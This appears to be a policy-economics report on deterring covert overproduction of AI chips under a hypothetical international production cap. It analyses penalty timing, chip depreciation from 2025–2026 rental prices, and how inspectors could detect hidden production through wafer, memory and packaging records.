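# Detection Delays, Falling Chip Values and Penalties for Secret AI Chip Production

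## Why the timing of a penalty matters under a cap on AI chip production

AI chips, or accelerators, are specialised processors for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Analysts commonly measure their capacity in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Work on the most capable models takes thousands of these chips, and very few companies can make them. Some researchers who want governments to slow AI development therefore focus on the chip supply. Governments could agree on a production cap, which limits how many AI chips, or how much computing capacity, the world's factories may produce in a given period.

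A chipmaker or a state could break a cap on AI chip production through covert overproduction, which means making extra chips and hiding them from inspectors. The inspectors might well find out eventually, but that would take time, and a court or a council of states would need more time to impose a penalty. In the meantime, the cheater sells or uses the chips. Whether the penalty deters cheating therefore depends on when it is imposed as well as how large it is, but the standard economic rule for setting the size of a penalty doesn't account for timing.

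No cap on AI chip production is in force. On 6 October 2026, Salib (2026) was still discussing, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, how the United States might get China to accept any mutual deal on the pace of AI. Evidence on cheating and its detection must therefore come mainly from export controls, price-fixing cartels and nuclear safeguards, which are only analogies for a chip cap.

### What a cap limits, and the rent it creates

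Computing capacity is a safer measure for a cap than the number of chips, because a maker could get around a limit on numbers by building more capacity into each chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a unit of capacity, the H100-equivalent, as 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They use the unit to limit how large a chip cluster owners may run without monitoring.

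Whatever the unit, a cap affects prices only if it binds, which means that buyers would take more chips at the going price than the cap allows. Buyers then bid against one another, and the price climbs until enough of them drop out. The cost of making a chip has not changed. The part of the price above production cost that exists because supply is limited is the scarcity rent. In an open market a gap like this tends to shrink, because makers who see it build more capacity. Under a cap they may not, so the rent lasts as long as the cap binds. (Chips can sell above cost for other reasons too, such as the market power of a dominant designer, and that margin would exist with or without a cap.)

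According to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, five large technology companies plan almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI infrastructure, and chip manufacturing is replacing electric power as the tightest constraint on them (CNAS, 2026). Factory capacity can expand, but if buyers already want more chips than factories can supply, a cap anywhere near current output would bind at once.

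Makers with a share of the permitted output would collect the rent on every chip they sold, and a maker that secretly produced beyond its share would also collect it on the extra chips. Under any cap, a tighter limit raises the rent and so makes cheating more profitable.

An example with invented numbers will serve for all the arithmetic. A cheater makes 100,000 undeclared chips. Each is worth $50,000 on the capped market and costs $10,000 to make, so the rent is $40,000 a chip and the whole batch brings

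($50,000 − $10,000) × 100,000 = $4 billion.

The numbers are invented but plausible. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each, so the example assumes that the cap has raised the price by about 60 percent. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 in breach of American export controls, with a median estimate of 660,000. If each undeclared chip were equivalent to one H100, the batch would be about 15 percent of that median. This comparison is useful only for scale, because covert overproduction requires hiding the manufacture itself, which is presumably harder than diverting chips that a factory has made openly.

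For simplicity, the example also assumes that the batch is too small to lower the market price, that concealment costs nothing, and that the cheater makes all the chips on one date. A real cheater would make somewhat less than $4 billion in profit.

### How two proposals would monitor new chips

Article VI of the MIRI draft comes closest to a production cap. It would have a new international organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, track each AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared data centre. Monitoring would cover the fabrication of logic chips (the main processors) and high-bandwidth memory, then testing, packaging and assembly, and every later sale and transfer. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could. Chips could move fairly freely between member states, but each transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the consensus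 of an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. Equipment would face the stricter rule because a factory yields chips for many years, while a chip, by the draft's estimate, lasts only a few.

Under the article's seventh paragraph, the Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips", but does not have to. The limits should allow enough production to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, while preventing a stockpile that a state could use for forbidden work after leaving the agreement. Scher and colleagues do not discuss how such a limit would affect prices. They think the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines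 that these chips require. They concede that China has an emerging supply chain of its own and that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), published by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. The forecasters recommend this scenario, "Plan A", but do not claim to predict it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a summary by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the chip controls. The two governments would order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers. Auditors inside the factories would check that new chips went to "whitesites", data centres that the other country's inspectors may visit. Another post on the same blog, *AI Chip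 Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, addresses the worry that a cheater could link ordinary phones and computers instead of using AI chips. By Plan A's estimate, training one frontier model that way would take about 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which even the Chinese government could not enlist in secret.

Plan A lets the stock of chips grow, so its controls need not make chips scarce as a binding cap would. In a forum discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter preferred a variant, "Plan A*", that relies mainly on heavily restricting the supply of computing capacity, and thought that this could by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Scarcity rent would matter seriously under that variant, and under Article VI if the Executive Council used its power to set limits.

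Both schemes start from factories that inspectors know about. Covert overproduction would happen either in a known factory that under-reports its output or on an undeclared production line. Even if the drafters are right that an undeclared line would be hard to build in secret, inspectors could still take months or years to find it.

### Becker's condition, and the dates it leaves out

The usual starting point for setting penalties is an essay by the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, declined to take obedience to the law for granted and treated the offender as someone who compares the return from an offence with its expected cost. The simplest form of the idea takes three quantities: the gain from the violation, G, the probability of punishment, p, and the penalty in money, F. Someone who complies gains nothing and loses nothing. Someone who cheats gains G for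 certain and loses F with probability p, so on average the cheater comes out ahead by G − p × F. Cheating stops paying when

p × F ≥ G.

Dividing both sides by p and G shows that the penalty multiple, the ratio of the penalty to the gain, must be at least 1/p. For the $4 billion batch, the penalty must be at least $5 billion if p is 0.8, $8 billion if p is 0.5, and $40 billion if p is 0.1. F is the total amount the enforcers take, including the profit, so an order to hand back just the $4 billion would deter only a cheater who was certain to face it.

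The rule assumes that a cheater cares only about the average outcome, not the risk. A cheater who likes risk responds more to a higher chance of punishment than to a heavier punishment. Inspectors cost money and a larger fine costs little, so a government could cut inspections and raise F to compensate. But fines for secret chip production soon reach a limit, because a $40 billion fine may exceed what a company owns, and no court can collect it from a state that refuses to pay.

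Timing is a separate problem from these well-known limits, and it arises even when Becker's condition seems to hold exactly, as it does with a probability p of 0.8 and a fine F of $5 billion. Suppose the chipmaker receives its $4 billion today, would pay the fine in five years, and discounts the future at 10 percent a year, roughly as a business does when it evaluates an investment. The fine is then worth about $3.1 billion today. Multiplied by 0.8, that is an expected penalty of $2.5 billion against a gain of $4 billion, which leaves an expected profit of $1.5 billion from cheating. If the gain also arrived gradually over the five years, discounting would reduce it too, and the penalty would fall short by less.

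The probability of detection, p, also doesn't reflect how long detection takes. If inspectors have the same chance every year of finding a hidden violation and never stop looking, they will almost certainly find it eventually. That puts p close to 1, so a fine barely above $4 billion satisfies the static rule even if discovery typically takes ten years. Even a slightly impatient cheater would then choose to break the cap, because the fine would come so long after the gain.

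### The seller, the operator and the state

How much the delay matters depends on who cheats, because different cheaters receive their gain at different times.

A chipmaker that sells the undeclared chips collects the whole $4 billion at about the time of delivery, and the buyer bears any later fall in their value. Because the seller is paid at once and penalised only later, every month of delay in the penalty works in its favour. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* mentions a loosely similar case under export controls, in which the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. In that case the buyer allegedly did the deceiving and there was no production cap to break, but the manufacturer had likewise sold its chips before anyone established where they went.

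An operator keeps the chips and earns from them by renting out computing time or running its own AI services. Its expected gain is about the same as a seller's, because a buyer would pay $50,000 for a chip only if the chip could earn that much over its life. But the operator first has to spend $1 billion making the batch, and it needs time to earn that back. If inspectors seize the chips within weeks, the operator has lost money even before a court fines it. If they seize the chips late, the operator has already collected most of the income and the chips have aged. Assuming for illustration that chips lose 30 percent of their value a year (price data can give a better figure), a batch worth $5 billion when new is worth $1.7 billion after three years. Seizing it then would take away less than half of what the operator expected to gain from the violation.

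A state may want capability that money does not measure, such as a trained model, a body of research or a military lead. Salib's argument rests on the premise that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and a government that thinks in terms of rank will not weigh a fine against a scarcity rent. Scher and colleagues worry in particular about "breakout", an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it. If a breakout succeeded, a penalty due two years later would be useless, since there might be nobody able to impose it. They propose gathering chips at monitored sites where other states could disable them, but this would not cover undeclared chips, which are by definition kept elsewhere.

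Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a government hiding 1.5 percent of its computing capacity would need more than a decade to reach a runaway acceleration of AI progress. That estimate applies if the monitored stock keeps growing. Under a tight cap, 100,000 hidden chips would be a larger share of the total, and the state that held them could expect to gain more from them.

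### Four symbols

Four quantities describe the timing.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| r | Discount rate | The yearly rate at which the cheater values later gains and losses less than present ones |
| δ (delta) | Depreciation rate | The yearly rate at which the income from a chip falls, through wear, better rivals or changes in demand |
| λ (lambda) | Detection rate | The chance per year that inspectors discover a violation that is still hidden |
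| L | Penalty delay | The time from discovery to the day the penalty takes effect |

The detection lag is the time from the start of a violation to its discovery. If the detection rate λ is constant, the lag averages 1/λ years, so a rate of 0.5 a year means an average lag of two years. The penalty delay L is added to this lag. If L is one year, the penalty would arrive an average of three years after the violation starts, though violators who are caught early would face it much sooner.

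The discount rate r and the depreciation rate δ are easy to confuse because both make the future count for less. The discount rate reflects how much less the cheater values all later gains and losses, including fines. It may be very high for a chief executive who expects to leave in two years, or for a government that fears losing a war. The depreciation rate is how fast the chip loses value, which determines how quickly an operator's income falls and how much is left to seize. It has no effect on a fine fixed in dollars.

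Enforcers can raise λ by paying for more inspection and shorten L by agreeing on procedures in advance, but they have little control over r. A cap might lower δ. The MIRI draft would also restrict research into better AI chips, and if new chips improved more slowly, old ones would stay profitable for longer. Inspectors would then need funding to look for hidden chips over more years.

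## How fast AI chips lose value

This report has so far assumed that AI chips lose 30 percent of their value a year. The hourly price of renting an H100 fell at about that rate between late 2023 and early 2026, but the price on a one-year contract fell much more slowly over a similar period and began rising in October 2025. The reasons chips lose value determine which pattern a cheater could expect under a production cap.

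### Wear, newer chips and demand

Chips can break, but many last a long time. Nvidia introduced its A100 in 2020, and in August 2026 NVIDIA wrote that customers were still using it commercially and committing to it for several more years. Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, relayed an analysts' note according to which Google was running seven- and eight-year-old chips of its own design at full capacity. These are examples of survivors. A measured failure rate would be better evidence, because it would also count the chips that broke, but public figures are scarce. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation*, an essay by a company that tracks rental prices, attributes more of the loss in value to new designs and training methods than to worn hardware, though only as a suspicion. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells.)

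A working chip loses value when a newer one does the same work for less. Suppose a new chip rents for $5 an hour and does four times the work of an old one. A customer who can get either will pay at most $1.25 an hour for the old chip. If the next generation halves the cost of the work, that maximum drops to about 63 cents, and at some point the old chip no longer earns enough to pay for its electricity and cooling. If the data centre cannot get more power, the owner may retire the chip sooner, because a newer one would earn more from the same supply. *AI Chip Lifespans*, a December 2025 note by Mihir Kshirsagar for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, relies heavily on this mechanism. He counted a new generation of Nvidia chips every 12 to 18 months.

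Nvidia's Blackwell chips can now produce 30 times as many tokens (the small units of text that language models process) per second as its older Hopper chips, which include the H100, did a year earlier, according to the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. Because the comparison spans a year, some of the gain may come from better software. Some also comes from hardware. The H100 lacks the circuits for 4-bit arithmetic that let Blackwell chips run compressed models faster, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*.

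The gap is much smaller when measured in dollars. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) calculated the cost of producing a million tokens on rented chips in constant use. On a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the cost was $0.16 with a Blackwell B200, $0.26 with an H100 and an estimated $0.28 with an A100. On a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time, the six-year-old A100 was cheapest at $0.12, against $0.15 for the B200 and $0.27 for the H100. The sparse figures for the two older chips come from different software set-ups, so the ranking is uncertain. More importantly, these costs depend on rents that have already adjusted. Almost any old chip is competitive if its rent is low enough, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast progress pushes rents down.

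Demand can push rents up or down. When customers want more computing than the available chips can supply, the newest chips sell out. The B200's low cost per token then no longer limits how much owners can charge for an H100, because customers can't get a B200 instead.

### Five or six years on the books

Companies also spread the cost of a chip over a fixed number of years in their accounts. This accounting life is an estimate that affects reported profit, and the resulting book value can differ widely from what a buyer would pay for the chip. With a six-year life and equal yearly charges, a $30,000 chip reduces profit by $5,000 a year and has a book value of $15,000 after three years. With a five-year life, the yearly charge is $6,000 and the book value after three years is $12,000. The large cloud companies use different lives, of about five or six years. Friedman pointed out in *How GPUs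 Became the Newest Financial Asset* that in February 2025 Amazon cut its figure from six years to five while Meta lengthened its own.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, accused the big technology companies of stretching these depreciation schedules to inflate their reported profits. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

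Nvidia responded to such criticism by saying that when chips become too slow to train the best models, their owners can still use them for inference (running models that are already trained) or sell them to someone who will. Kshirsagar doubted that there were enough buyers. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre equipment a year, and he thought the market for used chips was a fraction of that size. Most businesses rent computing power instead of owning it. A buyer of used chips also needs a building with power, cooling and networking, and the companies that have such buildings are mostly the ones that would be selling the chips.

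Kshirsagar used rents to test demand for used chips, reasoning that if demand were strong, owners could charge enough to recover what they had paid. H100 rents had fallen from over $8 an hour at their peak to around $2.50, and on 17 December 2025 the price-data company Silicon Data put them at $2.10, with the A100 at $1.35. Kshirsagar believed these rents covered little more than running costs. He expected that once Blackwell chips were plentiful, running H100s in data centres short of power would make no sense at any rent. ARPU reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had joked that "you couldn't give Hoppers away" after Blackwell began shipping.

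The research firm Alpine Macro argued in the same month that such fears were overstated. According to Ma's summary of its note, better software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as at launch. Inference was growing faster than training, and a larger number of old chips can often replace a few new ones for inference. China's demand also far exceeded its supply, and a black market would serve buyers there whatever the two governments banned.

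### Rents since October 2025

Rental prices over the following months weakened the argument that old chips would soon be worth very little. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The firm surveys more than 100 providers and customers every month and checks their answers against transactions. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and by March hardly anyone could find spare chips for any length of contract. SemiAnalysis attributed the shortage mainly to coding tools and other AI agents that use large amounts of computing. Expensive memory worsened it by raising server prices, which led some operators to delay or abandon new data centres.

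Later figures are consistent with this. *Какая амортизация GPU?* ("What GPU depreciation?", 2026), an August report on the Russian technology site iXBT, cited Silicon Data figures showing that H100 rents rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reported that the cloud company Nebius raised its list price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October. List prices exceed what large customers pay, but companies do not normally raise them when demand is weak.

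Reports from October 2026 also describe increases for every Nvidia chip they cover, though the reported sizes differ. Asianet Newsable and *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*, another iXBT article, both used figures from Ornn that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published.

| Chip | Rise in rent since January 2026, Asianet Newsable | Rise in rent since January 2026, iXBT |
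|---|---|---|
| H200 | 160% | 143% |
| B200 | 120% | 111% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | about 65% | 73% |
| H100 | 35% | 54% |
| A100 | Up, no figure | 9% |

Asianet Newsable gives the range from 9 to 143 percent a different meaning, as the amount by which rents exceeded the level they would have reached if they had declined in a straight line over six years. This would explain the discrepancy for the H100. Nine months of such a decline would remove an eighth of the starting rent, so a rent 35 percent above January's would be 54 percent above the line. It doesn't explain the H200 figures, because a rise of 160 percent would put the rent almost 200 percent above the line. It doesn't fit the A100 either, because the rent would then be lower than in January, and Asianet Newsable itself reports that it was higher. The direction of the change is therefore much more reliable than any of the percentages.

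The measured change in rents also depends on the starting date. H100 and B200 rents dipped about 23 percent below their January level during the first quarter, according to the iXBT article. An H100 rent 35 percent above its January level would be 75 percent above that low point. Such swings explain how Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* could report in May, again from Ornn's data, that H100 rents had risen 63 percent in a single month. Tunguz, a venture investor, recorded B200 rents on Ornn's index rising from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. Prices for one-year contracts moved far less.

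These prices refute Kshirsagar's reading of the H100 market as a permanent collapse, but they do not settle whether five or six years is the right accounting life. Burry's estimate runs to 2028, and the H100 has not yet reached its sixth year. The best evidence for long lives comes from the A100, which has. Ornn found that customers were renting 90 percent of the listed A100 capacity in September 2026, up from 74 percent in March, even though providers were offering more of it. But rents rose because of a shortage, which may pass, and not because the chips had become harder to displace for technical reasons. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reported that two investors had turned down deals in computing markets because they were unsure the shortage would last. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* argued that even the companies selling computing power cannot know the long-term depreciation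 schedule, since it depends on whether their customers keep finding valuable uses for it.

### Turning prices into a yearly rate

The depreciation rate δ follows from any two prices. If a chip's rent goes from P₀ to P₁ in t years, the constant rate that connects them is

δ = ln(P₀ / P₁) / t,

where ln is the natural logarithm. This rate compounds continuously, so a δ of 35 percent leaves e^(−0.35), or 70 percent, of the income after one year. That is the 30 percent yearly loss in the earlier example.

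SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* contains price histories that give different rates of decline for the same chip. The firm's composite index, which combines hourly prices from many providers with its contract survey, fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, a δ of 35 percent a year over roughly two and a half years. The middle of the range for one-year contracts fell from $3.05 in the first half of 2023 to $2.40 in April 2026, a δ of 8 percent a year. The contract rate would be 23 percent a year if measured only to the low of October 2025.

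The contracts are the better guide to a chip's value to its owner. SemiAnalysis observes that customers rent most computing power for six months or longer at privately negotiated prices, and that posted hourly prices are often slow to change. The composite also gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies, and it starts close to the 2023 rush to buy chips. Almost all of its decline happened before July 2025, and it then stayed near $2.80 for eight months, a change that a single average rate does not show.

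Ornn's data allow an estimate that looks forward. Its analysts publish prices for contracts of different lengths, and in August 2026 their three-year H100 price was 68.2 percent of the one-month price, while the five-year price was 59.8 percent. The average rent for months 37 to 60 that these two figures imply is

(60 × 59.8 − 36 × 68.2) / 24 ≈ 47 percent

of the one-month price. The middle of that period is four years away, so the implied δ is about 19 percent. The same calculation gives 8 percent for the A100 and 29 percent for the B200. It is striking that the oldest chip has the slowest expected decline, perhaps because it has already lost most of what newer designs could take from it. Ornn warns that its figures are analysts' indications and not prices at which anyone has offered to trade. Customers who commit for five years may also get a discount for doing so, in which case the calculation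 overstates the expected fall.

Prices for used chips suggest faster losses. Friedman put an H100 less than a year old at $18,000 to $25,000 and one more than two years old at $7,000 to $12,000. If those groups are about two years apart in age, the midpoints imply a δ of around 40 percent. But the resale market is thin, and asking prices vary widely. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, found refurbished A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory at about $7,800, while a commenter on Reddit put used ones at $2,000 to $4,000. Laurent cautioned that such figures do not establish a general discount from the price of new chips. Hashrate Index reported prices of $7,800 to $18,900 for used A100s, depending on version and condition.

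Most of these estimates fall between 10 and 35 percent, and the timing of a cheater's earnings differs greatly between those two rates.

### The share of lifetime value earned by year T

Consider an operator that keeps its undeclared chips. Let a be the yearly income from one new chip after running costs. After t years the chip earns a × e^(−δt) a year. The operator also discounts later income at the rate r, so from the day the chip starts work, the income at time t is worth

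a × e^(−δt) × e^(−rt) = a × e^(−(r+δ)t).

Adding up this income from the start until year T gives

a × (1 − e^(−(r+δ)T)) / (r + δ).

If the chip could run for ever, the exponential term would shrink to zero and the total would be a / (r + δ). Dividing the income up to year T by that total leaves the share of lifetime value that the operator has already earned:

1 − e^(−(r+δ)T).

The share does not depend on the initial income a, so it is the same for a cheap chip and an expensive one. It depends on the discount rate and the depreciation rate only through their sum. An impatient operator whose chips lose value slowly can therefore have the same earning profile as a patient operator whose chips lose value quickly, although their chips would differ in value at year T. The shares below assume that r is 10 percent.

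| Years of use (T) | Share earned if δ = 10% | Share earned if δ = 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 36% |
| 2 | 33% | 59% |
| 3 | 45% | 74% |
| 5 | 63% | 89% |
| 8 | 80% | 97% |

Suppose the lifetime income from the batch of 100,000 undeclared chips is worth $5 billion, whether the chips depreciate slowly or fast. After three years, the operator has earned about $2.3 billion of this in the slow case and $3.7 billion in the fast case. It recovers the $1 billion production cost after 13 months in the slow case and 6 months in the fast case. If the chips are seized, the operator loses the income it has not yet earned.

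The assumption that a chip runs for ever hardly matters at a δ of 35 percent, since by the tenth year the income is down to 3 percent of its initial level. At 10 percent it matters a good deal. If every chip stops working after N years, the share becomes

(1 − e^(−(r+δ)T)) / (1 − e^(−(r+δ)N)),

and with a six-year life the three-year shares rise to 65 percent for slow depreciation and 79 percent for fast.

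Rising rents make δ negative. If rents climb by 10 percent a year and the operator discounts at 10 percent, the two effects cancel and every year of the chip's life is worth the same. With a six-year life, the operator has earned exactly half the chip's value after three years. (The version without an end date does not work here, because it adds up an infinite number of equally valuable years.) Rents in 2026 jumped instead of climbing steadily. Suppose a chip has been losing income at 35 percent a year, its rent suddenly rises by 40 percent at the end of the second year, and the old decline then resumes. The operator had expected to have earned 59 percent of the chip's lifetime value by then, but has earned only 51 percent because the remaining income is now larger. The lifetime value is 16 percent higher than planned.

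That example applies the jump to income after running costs, but a jump in rent would have a stronger effect. If an H100 costs $1 an hour to run (a made-up figure), the rise in contract prices from $1.70 to $2.35 almost doubles the owner's margin, from $0.70 to $1.35. The margin also shrinks faster than the rent when rents fall. Values of δ taken from rents therefore understate how sharply a chip's profits can rise or fall.

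The only rents that matter to a seller of undeclared chips are those that buyers expect on the day of the sale. Buyers will pay more if they expect rents to stay high.

### How a cap would change the rate

A production cap would work directly on the cause of most depreciation, the arrival of better chips. A simple model of supply and demand shows the effect. Let g be the yearly growth of the world's computing capacity and d the yearly growth of the amount that customers would use if the rent stayed the same. Let ε be the percentage by which they reduce their use when the rent goes up by 1 percent. The rent for a unit of capacity then changes each year by roughly

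(d − g) / ε.

In a hypothetical case where the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 1, demand grows by 40 percent a year and capacity by 60 percent, rents fall by about 20 percent a year. If a cap limits capacity growth to 5 percent while demand still grows by 40 percent, rents rise by about 35 percent a year, and an old chip gains value as it ages. A lower ε would make both changes in rents larger, and SemiAnalysis describes current demand as relatively insensitive to price.

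A limit on total computing capacity would keep old chips scarce, because better designs could not increase the supply. Better designs can get around a limit on the number of chips, so old chips would lose value almost as fast under that limit as they would with no cap.

The shortage of 2026 resembles a binding cap in that supply could not keep up, and SemiAnalysis concluded that the higher rents were lengthening the useful life of existing chips. China is another partial analogy, because American export controls restrict what it can buy. In October 2026 Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reported an offer of H100 servers, each with eight chips, at 84,000 yuan a month for five years. The earlier quote for a one-year lease in another region was 87,000 yuan. A supplier that expected rents to collapse would give a much larger discount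 for a five-year commitment. If these two quotes reflected only expected rents, they would imply a depreciation rate below 2 percent.

Purchase prices in China are consistent with this. Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* recorded a price of 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 server in September. At the highest rent then on offer, 85,000 yuan a month, the buyer would need 40 months to recover the price even with no running costs, so the purchase makes sense only if the server keeps earning for well over three years. IntuitionLabs, citing the Financial Times, reports that black-market prices of restricted Nvidia chips more than doubled in the first half of 2026.

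The Chinese evidence is thin because it rests on single quotes, and the five-year offer had not yet led to a signed contract. Rents also rose in countries that can buy chips freely, so export controls cannot fully explain the increase. At around 7 yuan to the dollar, the five-year offer comes to about $2 per chip-hour, no more than American customers pay.

Chips could keep losing value quickly even under a cap. Designers would continue to improve them unless the agreement also restricted their research, as the MIRI draft would. Under a limit on capacity, those improvements would take the form of lower power consumption, which can be enough to make owners replace old chips where electricity is scarce. An agreement that restricted what companies may do with AI would also reduce demand for legal computing, which would lower rents.

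A cheater would have to consider that the cap might not last. If the agreement has a yearly chance h of collapsing and ending the scarcity rent, the expected rent shrinks by h each year on top of ordinary depreciation. A 10 percent yearly chance of collapse would raise the depreciation rate δ for that rent from 5 percent to 15 percent.

Secrecy also makes chips harder to pass on to new users and to repair. NVIDIA argues that its chips hold their value because other customers or cloud companies can easily take them over, but the operator of a secret data centre cannot advertise for new customers when the old ones leave. The operator also can't ask the manufacturer for repairs under warranty, which Chinese buyers appear to value. Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium* described sellers charging openly for brand and warranty. Physical failures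 matter little in an ordinary data centre with spare parts, but they could considerably shorten the life of a hidden one. A state that wants the chips for its own military or research work would care less about customers, but it would still need spare parts. It might also keep using chips that no company would find profitable to run, and keep any models it had trained on them after the chips failed.

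H100 rental prices fell quickly until about the middle of 2025 but have not since, so AI chips do not always lose value quickly. Under a cap tight enough to create a large scarcity rent, it is more natural to start by assuming that chips that can reach the market depreciate slowly, though hidden chips with few uses may still lose value fast. If inspectors find a secret data centre after three years, its equipment could already have earned three quarters of its lifetime value or less than half, depending on how fast it depreciates.

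## How long it takes to discover secret production

The delay between cheating and a penalty begins when a factory starts its first undeclared wafer, months before the cheater has an extra chip to sell. A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory prints dozens of processors at once. How long the delay lasts depends on which stages of production inspectors can see and whether the extra chips come from a factory they already visit.

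### From the first wafer to the penalty

An advanced wafer spends about three to four months in the factory. A packaging plant then cuts it up and mounts each working processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Packaging and testing take another month or two, and then a server maker builds the chips into machines. These durations are rough, because factories differ and a rushed order can move faster.

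| Stage | Rough duration | What inspectors can observe or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer production | 3–4 months | Count wafers in and out, read machine logs, check purchases of chemicals |
| Packaging and testing | 1–2 months | Count memory deliveries, packaged chips and rejects |
| Shipment and installation | Weeks to months | Check serial numbers, customs records, power use and cooling equipment |
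| First suspicion | Days to years after production starts | Notice a count that does not add up, receive a tip, or find a chip where it should not be |
| Proof | Months to years | Obtain records, interview staff, trace the chips |
| Decision | Months to years | Persuade a court or a council of states |
| Penalty | Immediate to years | Collect the fine, seize the chips or impose sanctions |

The detection lag ends when a suspicion is specific enough to identify the violator. The penalty delay L is the time it then takes to prove the violation, decide on a penalty and collect it. In practice, the boundary between the two can be blurred. American prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the customer in question long before the indictment made the allegations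 public, so the scheme was already in trouble by the time outsiders discovered it.

The cheater spends money but earns nothing during the first five or six months, so if inspectors stop the batch at the packaging plant, the cheater loses money even without a fine.

### Extra chips from a declared factory

A factory that inspectors already visit could hide extra chips by underreporting its yield, the share of processors that work. Suppose a plant processes 20,000 wafers a month and 60 AI processors fit on each. It makes 14.4 million processors a year, including defective ones, so 100,000 is about 0.7 percent of its output. If 66.7 percent of the processors work, the plant can hide 100,000 working ones by reporting a yield of 66.0 percent and recording the difference as scrap. An inspector who counts only wafers would have little chance of noticing, since yields vary by more than that for innocent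 reasons.

Nuclear inspectors have long faced the same difficulty. In a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb.

Chip inspectors have an advantage because they can compare the records of several companies. An H100 carries five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 100,000 extra chips would need 500,000 extra stacks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, points out that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory for the leading chips. TSMC dominates advanced packaging, and no rival has comparable scale or yield. A cheating factory would have to falsify its own records and get false ones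 from a memory maker and a packaging plant. This check becomes much weaker if one government controls all three, as China's might with a fully domestic supply chain.

Involving more companies also means more people could reveal the secret production. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, including those about chip production.

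An export control case shows both the value and the limits of counting chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 chips would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the invented batch. The discrepancy is a strong reason to investigate, but it does not establish where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

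### A factory that nobody has declared

The alternative is to build a secret factory, which MIRI's researchers think would be very hard to hide, mainly because so few companies can supply what it needs. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through this supply chain than search for secret data centres, which they think could be difficult to detect. They add that a network of small data centres may be able to train a model together, so finding only the large ones would not be enough.

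Much of their confidence comes from the equipment required. A factory for the most advanced chips costs well over $10 billion and takes years to build. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines weigh more than 150 tonnes each and depend on ASML for parts and maintenance. A secret buyer would need to obtain several of them without ASML or the Dutch government noticing, then recruit experienced engineers without alerting their former employers.

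Koopmanschap and Barten state that covert factories cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because the complexity and size required make them infeasible to build. They expect this to hold for some years. They do not test this judgement, as their detailed analysis concerns data centres. The judgement also applies only to the best chips. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has made 7-nanometre processors with older lithography machines, which are far more numerous and harder to account for. A state willing to accept slower chips and low yields could more easily hide a production line. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that secret factories will become feasible as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, though they think the data centres using the chips would by then be even harder to find.

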